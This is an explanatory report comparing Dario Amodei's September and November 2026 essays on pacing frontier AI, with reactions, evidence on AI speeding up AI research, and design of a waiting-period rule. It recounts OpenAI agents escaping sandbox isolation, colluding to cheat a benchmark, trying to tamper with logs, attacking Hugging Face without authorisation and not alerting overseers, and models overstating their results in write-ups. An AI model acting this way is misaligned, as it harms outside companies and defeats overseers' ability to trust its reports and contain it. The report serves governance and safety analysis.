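# Dario Amodei's Two Essays on Slowing Frontier AI: What the November 2026 Essay Added to September's

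## The two essays and the eleven weeks between them

Dario Amodei is the chief executive and a co-founder of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of AI models. He published two essays on the speed of AI development in 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposed five principles for a US law and listed steps that Anthropic was already taking on its own.

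Amodei started out as a biologist and moved into AI in 2014, hoping that it would speed up medical research. By his own account he was working on the risks of AI by 2016, well before Anthropic existed. The company's founding idea, which he calls the "Race to the Top," is that a developer with careful habits can get its rivals to be more careful too. Good researchers choose that developer for a particular safety practice and tell the firms they turned down why, and those firms then take an interest in the practice. He concedes that the strategy works best for whichever company is in the lead, and that a company in the lead also speeds up everybody else.

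Both essays use several technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models yet built. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, and a misaligned system is one that pursues other aims. Pacing is Amodei's word for slowing, but not halting, the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

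Recursive self-improvement, or RSI, is the use of AI models to improve the next generation of AI models. In September, Amodei used the term for a process already under way across the industry. The extreme case, in which models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding, is called full RSI. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’*, uses "RSI" more narrowly, for a final stage in which AI designs, trains and tests its own successor with no human in the loop.

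### Why a slowdown now and not in 2023

Amodei links to an earlier call to slow AI down, a 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute that asked for a pause on giant AI experiments, and says the idea made little sense at the time. He argues that the extra months would have been of little use because the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents, carrying out tasks in the world by themselves, and were not capable of much deception or of serious cyberattacks. Studying alignment on such models would have been like running psychology experiments on bacteria.

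By 2026 Amodei thought the situation had reversed. Current models, in his view, are good enough, and go wrong in interesting enough ways, that researchers can learn from them both how to build AI well and what happens when someone builds it badly. If a slowdown gave developers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and they spent it on alignment, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He adds that the public would have longer to decide how it wants the technology used.

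This argument is about what a slowdown would be good for, and it does not settle when to start one. A more capable model will presumably be more useful to study than the one before it, so by the same reasoning it would always be better to wait another year. The essay's urgency comes from two events in the summer of 2026.

One was a change of speed. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He thought that, if left unchecked, this could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control the results. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement from which Amodei took his phrase. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The statement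 warned that automated AI research might accelerate beyond human understanding or control, and said that every company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone.

But they asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that deliberate pacing would need, so that slowing down would be an option. Two months later, Amodei argued that the slowdown itself had to begin.

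### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

The other event was a hacking spree by AI agents at OpenAI between 7 and 13 July. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether AI can find and exploit weaknesses in real software. Each agent had its own sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment meant to keep it apart from the others. About 1,200 of them got around this by turning a shared server into a message board (SC Magazine UK, *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*), where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages (Axios, *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026).

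Most of what outsiders know about the agents' behaviour comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group. They spent a total of six days on OpenAI's premises, which is not long for an incident of this size. OpenAI redacted parts of their report, but they state that, except where they say otherwise, it removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions.

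Greenblatt's summary (2026), under the same title, gives the order of events. Within four hours the agents had a universal cheat for ExploitGym. The scoring system would not necessarily accept it, so they divided up the work and spent several days researching how to trick the scorer, which included trying to tamper with logs. Along the way, without being asked to, about 700 agents joined in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers.

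In the agents' messages excerpted in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), one agent is asked to accept "permadeath" while another argues that the sacrifice could "save hundreds". Agents often noted that breaking into real companies was not part of their assignment, but most continued. One reasoned that the task was impossible and that its peers were doing the same. Another would not delete or reboot Hugging Face's systems, citing "huge ethical risks", but kept using the access it had stolen. A few considered alerting OpenAI but did not.

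Amodei described the swarm as "a fanatically devoted collective". The extracts support the devotion, though they also show some scruples. He accepted that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worried that the next swarm could do catastrophic damage if it were as misaligned as July's and more capable. Given the speed of progress, he feared that "in 6–12 months" (between March and September 2027, counting from September 2026) such a swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under a single controller. He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars.

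That fear rests on an extrapolation that a reader may doubt. The July agents broke into another company while cheating on a test, and it takes a further step to suppose that a stronger swarm would seize the internet. But the argument does not depend on the botnet scenario. According to Axios, researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, something besides those controls has to improve before the agents do. Amodei also refused to treat the incident as one company's failure. Similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wanted every frontier company to act as if this one had happened to it.

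### The three steps

The plan in the September essay has three parts, and Amodei says they need not come strictly in order.

1. Embedded evaluators. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Each frontier company would take in a team of them, from METR for instance, on a continuing basis. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of finished models and also of the training processes behind them. The precedent is banking, where supervisors sometimes sit among a bank's own staff.
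2. Democratic coordination. Frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Some forms of such coordination are legally difficult, and Amodei says they will need government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that anyone complies.

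Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else, and called on governments to require the same of the other frontier companies.

Anthropic chose embedded evaluators, which Amodei presents as the step that makes a pacing commitment verifiable. They can confirm that a company is going as slowly as it promised, but a company can host them and still build as fast as it likes. In the September plan, all the slowing was to come from the two kinds of coordination, which Anthropic could not deliver by itself.

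The democracies could not deliver all of it either. In a later passage of the essay, quoted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Amodei says that their pacing "will be limited by the lead" US companies hold over authoritarian regimes, chiefly China's. If they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead. According to Parekh, by November Amodei was putting the lead at rarely more than six to twelve months. Since he hoped to gain an "extra year or two", most of the extra time depends on global coordination, which is the hardest part of the plan to get.

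### First reactions

The essay appeared in a week when people were already nervous about AI. Days earlier, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned and accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy, 2026, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen the safeguards (Gibson, 2026, *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*). In Washington, legislators were pressing the Speaker of the House to keep members in session and act on AI.

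Leaders of three other AI developers endorsed the essay within nine hours, Berkowitz reported in Axios. Amodei published it at 10 a.m. Eastern time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, posted "Dario is right". At 12:30 p.m. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, wrote at 7 p.m. that the essay's direction was right but "the details need working through".

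Altman wrote at more length that weekend, as quoted in ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press report. He said that pacing would be worth the downsides and that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He named international coordination as the area where the companies would need the government's help. Amodei had also wanted the government to help with agreements among the companies themselves.

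Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, responded on 13 September. According to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he backed deliberate pacing and stronger safeguards, and asked for governance that reaches beyond a few companies. *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'* (Compton, 2026) reports that he also called for broader access to AI and more control by the businesses that use it. Microsoft sells AI to other businesses, so it is natural for it to want both. On 14 September, the company published a code of conduct on human control of AI.

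Agreeing committed these executives to little. The posts that Berkowitz quotes contain no figure for how much slower anyone should go, and Berkowitz was waiting to see whether the companies could agree on what "slow" means. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was blunter, and dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they did not, he said, their position would look like "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by established companies to get rules written in their own favour. He meant the dare as a taunt, but it is a fair test, and Anthropic had not yet met it, because hosting evaluators does not amount to pacing.

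Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, disagreed outright. He and Amodei both spoke at Dreamforce, a technology conference, a few days after the essay came out. Huang told the audience that "we don't need any new laws" and that the industry should run as fast as it can (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*). He repeated the point in an interview on 18 September (CBS News, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*), but added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*). Nvidia has an obvious stake, because a slower build-out could mean less demand for advanced chips. ABC News notes that stocks slipped for this reason on the first trading morning after the essay.

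The White House was even more hostile. Duster (2026), in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, reported for NPR that President Trump first responded on 13 September by saying that "negative forces" were predicting things that would not happen. The next day Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". He posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that only China was pleased by the campaign against AI and data centres. CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026) reported the same dismissal. Trump also phoned Huang during a podcast recording that Monday, and the two agreed on speakerphone that there was too much alarmism about AI.

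### From September to November

The administration's line softened within weeks, at least on paper. The main dates run as follows.

- 12 September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorse it the same day.
- 13 September: Nadella backs pacing. Trump plays down the calls for a slowdown.
- 14 September: Trump calls AI doom a hoax. Microsoft publishes its code of conduct.
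- 18 September: Huang tells CBS News that AI development should go "as fast as we can".
- 29 September: AI companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, on the date that the law firm Arnold & Porter gives. Amodei later credits it with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators.
- 2 October: News comes out that Huang pressed Amodei at the White House over his warnings. Stan (2026), in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei’s AI warnings at the White House*, adds that Huang led the push to rename AI "super intelligence".
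- 13 October: Nadella calls for an "emergency brake" on advanced AI and says that those who deploy it should not simply rely on the model makers' assurances, in Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft CEO Nadella Calls for ‘Emergency Brake’ on Advanced AI* (2026), a Bloomberg report.
- October: A draft AI bill leaks.
- 3 November: The midterm elections bring what Parekh calls a "blue wave" for the Democrats.
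- 30 November: Amodei publishes Part 2.

Amodei did not change his diagnosis in those eleven weeks. In Part 2 he still holds that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, but that the industry must go slowly enough to steer. He did change the form of his plan, which in September was a sequence of commitments and negotiations with most of the detail left open. In November he outlined a statute that would bind only companies at or near the frontier, and listed things Anthropic had begun to do without one. Some of these slow its work, including a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may do research aimed at making future models more capable. They partly meet Sacks's dare, although Amodei calls them experiments and not permanent commitments.

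Some of the measures in the November essay concern internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model, whether or not it releases the model. Two more involve model weights and misuse classifiers. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Misuse classifiers are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers. The figures in the table come from Parekh's summary of the second essay.

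| Measure | September essay | November essay: proposed for US law | November essay: Anthropic's own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company should host them; Anthropic commits alone | A legal requirement, modelled on bank supervision | Evaluators have begun work |
| Risk assessment | Not one of the three steps | Due whenever training or internal deployment of a frontier model starts; companies must disclose serious incidents | None listed |
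| Testing and auditing | Common safety standards, agreed among companies in democracies | Mandatory tests by government or licensed third parties, who could block releases and internal training | None listed |
| Waiting period before a new model may help build the next | Not one of the three steps | 60 to 90 days | 14 days; safety and security work exempt |
| Limits on capability growth | Limits on the rate of "unchecked" progress, with no figure in the three steps | Capability thresholds that block training or deployment unless safety and security keep up | Pretraining of the next model delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January |
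| Release of new models | Not one of the three steps | Testers could block a release | General release of new frontier models paused until misuse classifiers improve |
| Safety staff | A promise to redouble safety and alignment work | Not one of the five principles | Dozens of technical staff moved to safety work; over 100 more moving |
| Security of model weights | Not one of the three steps | Covered by the capability thresholds | Restricted computing clusters for the most sensitive models; over 18,000 security issues fixed |
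| State law | Not one of the three steps | Federal law as a floor, so that states may go further | Not applicable |
| China | Coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible | Tighter export controls alongside the law | Not applicable |

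## How far AI already builds AI

Both of Amodei's essays depend on the claim that AI is speeding up its own development. In September he gave this as the main reason for the summer's faster progress. In November he wrote that AI "isn’t yet capable" of building its successors without people.

### From chip arithmetic to full RSI

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, quotes the November passage at length. Amodei argues that RSI is a broad spectrum of activities, though people often treat it as all or nothing. The low end includes jobs that AI companies have given to their models for years, such as making the mathematical operations on their chips more efficient and writing code to filter data. The high end is full RSI, with no human involvement. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of full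 RSI and that it would be dangerous for any company to do it. He proposes the waiting period as a way for the law to draw a line somewhere between the two ends.

He describes only the two ends. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, has a finer scale for the middle. It lists more than sixty tasks that make up the work of a frontier company, from deciding what to study to reporting the findings, and rates each from 0 to 5. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it speeds up parts of the task while a person mostly directs the work and reviews everything. At 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Full RSI would require a 5 on every task that matters, but a company could speed up a lot with 2s and 3s. Epoch AI admits that the ratings are subjective and that future systems might make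 progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

The two essays are compatible, because September's claim is about speed, November's is about autonomy, and AI can make research faster long before it can do research alone. September's wording can confuse readers, though. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen" at Anthropic, and linked to the company's page on the subject. That page, *When AI builds itself*, reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet." The spectrum in the November essay clears up the confusion.

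The September essay's claim is still the harder of the two to establish, because it is about causes. It would require showing that progress is faster than before and that AI is the main reason, not just that Anthropic's staff use AI all day.

### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the most detail about its own research, in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) and its sequel, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (18 November 2026). By mid-August its research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and $2,400 by October. The heaviest users reached as much as $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

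OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often the agents succeed at tasks researchers give them. The classifier grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed and left out those whose outcome was uncertain. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the November results. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. Agents did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding on 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but only 25% of jobs writing the code that runs finished models for users.

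Doubling in seven months is fast, but these percentages cover only the tasks researchers chose to hand over, and sensible researchers hand over tasks an agent has some chance of doing. The 46% therefore doesn't measure the share of OpenAI's research that AI does. OpenAI also found that high-level planning was a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed a person to step in at least once.

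The agents look much weaker by a stricter standard. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) looks at how long a task can be before agents succeed at it less than 80% of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for September's best models. Naam says this is 133 times the figure inside OpenAI and 177 times the figure inside Google, which would make those figures about twelve and nine minutes. Part of the gap may exist because some of the tasks are impossible, an objection Naam considers. If more than a fifth of the longer tasks are impossible, no agent could succeed at 80% of them.

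### Why eight times the code is not eight times the progress

Anthropic reports that its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. A pseudonymous commenter, Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read a similar multiple off OpenAI's November charts, but noticed that the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. If a shortage of code had been holding research back, the extra code should have led to many more experiments.

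Other things were evidently holding it back. Before a new idea in AI research improves a model, someone has to think of it, someone has to write the code, the experiment has to wait for computing power and then run, and someone has to decide whether the result is good enough to try at a larger scale. Faster coding shortens one of these steps. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate, and it expects computing power to matter more as other obstacles shrink. It says people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

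*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model to show how speeding up researchers can produce a smaller speed-up in AI progress. In the model, capabilities grow through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed.

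Suppose a researcher spends half of the working day on code, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast but changes nothing else. Ten hours of work now take a little over five and a half, so the researcher is about 1.8 times as fast. Algorithms then improve about 1.3 times as fast, which is the square root of the researcher's speedup. If algorithms account for half of the growth in capabilities and training compute for the other half, total progress speeds up by about 17%.

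The inputs are invented, and the model leaves out any help AI gives with ideas or analysis. Even so, an eightfold increase in code probably overstates the gain in coding, since some of the new code is longer than necessary and some nobody would have bothered to write by hand.

### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The main evidence for the September essay's claim came out after the essay. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Its main conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on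 well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's capability scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR used an in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Other choices of method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) adds that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR included the newest unreleased internal models.

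METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025.

If that guess is right, Amodei's claim that AI was the main driver was justified for Anthropic. His timing is less certain, because he dated the change to roughly the summer of 2026, while METR measures the faster pace from the previous October. He also made a stronger claim than Anthropic had a month earlier. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the same report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators.

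The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". In a securities filing in early November, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

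Cotra also uses the model of research to estimate how much more productive researchers would need to be for total progress to double. If training compute grew as before, algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, and researchers would need to be four to nine times as productive. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra settles on a speed-up of roughly ten, as if every researcher had ten days for each calendar day. That is far more than quicker coding could deliver in the example above, so either AI now helps with much of the rest of the job or progress has not doubled.

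Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times, but this is limited support for Cotra's figure because people are poor judges of their own speed-up. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report and found it to be weak evidence, because the sample was small and the framing was poor. Earlier METR research had also shown that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

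Outsiders cannot check most of the case for a doubling, so the public has to take METR's word for the most important conclusion. METR states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. Naam calls this irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace soon. Anthropic's reason is at least consistent with pacing.

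### Google's different answer

The evidence is thinner for Amodei's September claim that RSI was starting to happen across the industry. In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the company's production code, but its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, points out that Argon's model card lists Google's thresholds for both automating and accelerating AI research as not reached.

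The head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November, when he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have meant the term in the broad sense, which includes AI tools that help build the next model. The October figures deserve more weight than an interview remark because they are measurements. They also show that a company can let AI write most of its code without seeing a change in its rate of progress.

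### Original research

None of this shows how close AI is to full RSI. A model that builds its own successor would need to come up with new methods and recognise which are worth pursuing, and most benchmarks do not test for that. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) points out that they cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

That post accompanies a July experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both results. Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own, but the gap between the agents' engineering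 and their research matches what OpenAI sees in its own logs.

Epoch AI ran a more exact test in October, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. The first two models also overstated their results in their write-ups. A human expert might catch that, but in full RSI no human expert would be checking, and the next model would be built on the mistake.

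Amodei's November statement that AI "isn't yet capable" is therefore well supported. His claim in the same sentence that it may be capable in the near future is harder to judge. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found no highly significant, fully autonomous contributions by AI to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding, and he thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

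Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure, so later tests may not settle the matter either. OpenAI wants to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028, a goal that falls short of full recursive self-improvement (RSI).

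## The waiting period before a new model may help build the next

Amodei proposes a waiting period to keep AI's growing role in research from turning into full recursive self-improvement. A company that has just trained a new frontier model would have to wait a fixed number of days before using it to work on future models. His September plan had no such measure.

The November essay describes two versions of the waiting period. The version proposed for US law would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could then lengthen it substantially, according to the passage that Lifland quotes. The version Anthropic has adopted lasts 14 days, and Amodei presents it as an experiment and a "first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that Anthropic may lengthen its wait over time. Reuters attributes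 the difference to commercial pressure, since investors want new models and Anthropic has to keep up with its rivals.

Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods absorb neutrons to keep the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor from accelerating out of control. The worry in AI is that each model will help build a better one in less time than the last one took.

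The wait is close to what Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls unconditional pacing, which slows development by the same amount whether or not a particular model looks dangerous. That makes the wait easier to apply than a rule based on risk, because nobody has to establish how risky a model is before holding it back. But a dangerous model could start work on its successor as soon as the wait ended, unless another rule stopped it.

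### Deployment lags

The AI Futures Project had suggested a much stricter version in August, about a week after the employees' statement on pacing. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) listed four options for US regulation, including a cap on the capability of models that companies use to automate AI research. Their best guess at a workable form was an age limit, under which companies could automate AI research only with models that had finished training at least a set number of months earlier, perhaps nine.

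They expected this to lengthen the takeoff, the period in which AI takes over AI research and progress speeds up. It would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or train the next model to share its own aims rather than its developers'. That benefit does not depend on how much the schedule slips, because it is much better to find out that a new model is misaligned before it helps build its successor.

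By November the idea had a name, "deployment lag". *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, which Lifland and a colleague posted as elifland and romeo (2026), defines a lag of X months as a rule that a company must do its AI research with models X months old, or with models no more capable than those it had trained X months ago. The paper contrasts this with a freeze, which bars any model above a set level of capability from doing AI research, however old it is.

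They thought research compute caps, which limit the computing power a company may use for research and development, were about as good as lags or slightly better, but said they might well change their minds. Politics aside, they would combine the two, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has more of its effect later. They published in a hurry because the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger had just argued for blocking internal deployment rather than capping compute. Amodei's essay came out six days later, so he was taking a side in an ongoing debate, though with a much shorter lag than the nine-month one from August.

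### The rule step by step

Anthropic's wait applies to "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities". The proposed law would cover "a frontier AI model with significantly greater capabilities", but it is unclear whether that means greater than the company's own last model or greater than the best model anyone has. If a rival is ahead, a new Claude might be a big improvement on the old one without advancing the industry's frontier, and on a literal reading Anthropic's wait would not apply to it. A statute would have to name both the model for comparison and the measure, such as a score on a combined index of benchmarks.

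Anthropic counts its 14 days from the end of training. That point is somewhat ambiguous, because training continues in stages after pretraining, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. A checkpoint from the middle of training may already do research better than any model the company has in use. If the waiting period started only after the last stage, the rule would need to specify whether staff could use the checkpoint before then.

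*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a post published on 11 November, gives the most detailed answer. It proposes that the developer send an auditor a hash of the checkpoint, a short fingerprint of its exact weights. Nobody at the company may use that checkpoint for anything except safety testing until X days have passed. Since any change to the weights changes the hash, the company cannot submit a hash early and swap in a better model later. It can keep training the same weights during the wait, because further training does not count as use, but the improved version is a new checkpoint with its own wait. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90.

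Amodei's two versions of the wait also forbid different uses of the new model. Anthropic promises not to apply it to "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", which is a test of purpose. Under the proposed law, the model could not "be used to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models", which is closer to a test of effect. Suppose a company has its new model write thousands of practice problems for training the next one. Many people would not call that research, but it plainly enhances the next model's capabilities, so the proposed law covers it more clearly than Anthropic's promise does.

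Safety and security work is exempt from Anthropic's wait. From the first day, the new model can search the company's systems for weaknesses or help researchers study how it behaves. The quoted wording also doesn't rule out using it for the company's accounts. The rule annawang proposes is stricter, allowing only safety testing inside the company. It would be easier to enforce, but it would keep alignment researchers from using the best model.

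If a model finishes training on 1 March, Anthropic's rule lets the safety and security teams use it immediately, while capability researchers keep using the previous model until 15 March. Under the proposed law, capability researchers would wait until 30 April with a 60-day wait or 30 May with a 90-day wait. With August's nine-month lag, they would wait until 1 December.

A wait is most useful if somebody tests the model during it. Testing is the whole point of annawang's design, whereas Anthropic promises only not to use the model in a certain way (Amodei covers risk assessments under a separate principle). According to annawang, more capable models will have problems that are harder to bring out in a short test, such as those that appear only when many agents work together, when a task is very long, or when a model has a memory. This is a reason for the wait to grow. The agents in the OpenAI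 incident worked for a week in July, so 14 days would allow one test of that length and not much more.

### Ways around the rule

Small upgrades are the most obvious problem. Suppose the law requires a wait whenever a new model scores ten points higher than the one before it. A company that improves its model by four points at a time would never have to wait, even though its model would be twenty points better after five upgrades.

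annawang's remedy is to compare each checkpoint with the last model that completed its wait, however many upgrades have come in between. The company's third upgrade would then be twelve points above that model and would have to wait. The first two still would not have to wait, so researchers could always be using a model somewhat better than any that had waited. A lower trigger would narrow this gap but make waits more frequent. annawang also proposes an absolute floor, so that weak models never have to wait, and a penalty for developers who say a model is exempt and later find that it is not.

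This depends on measuring capabilities well. Kinniment and colleagues found that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, so a precise trigger would be harder to defend in a dispute.

The line between safety research and capability research is at least as hard to draw. Getting a model to follow instructions more reliably is alignment research, but it also makes the model more useful. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a version of a compute cap that counts anything that improves capabilities at all as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This includes experiments on algorithms, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to help with any of these. They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody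 can get large capability gains from the exempt work.

If the waiting period used a definition this broad, companies couldn't use the new model for much of their alignment research for two or three months, and Amodei wants pacing mainly to gain time for that research. A test based on the purpose of the work would avoid this problem, but staff would be tempted to describe their projects in whatever way passes. The looser test is probably good enough for a 14-day experiment, since staff would gain little by cheating. Companies would have a much stronger motive to relabel work under a 90-day legal requirement, so the law would need something closer to the broad definition.

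A company can also follow the rule and lose very little. Its researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait, and Gould and Bostock point out that it is only slightly behind the new one. The company could make up some of the difference by running more copies of the previous model. This affects the time gained more than any of the loopholes do, because the rule is meant to allow it.

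### Checking compliance

Lifland's post on compute disclosures describes what an auditor would have to establish. The auditor would have to confirm that no internal computing job is running a restricted model for forbidden work, which requires telling internal jobs from those that serve customers. The auditor would also have to confirm that the company isn't getting around the rule by doing its AI research through the public version of its own model or through another company's released model. Finally, the auditor would have to account for all of the company's computing power, because a hidden cluster could be running forbidden work.

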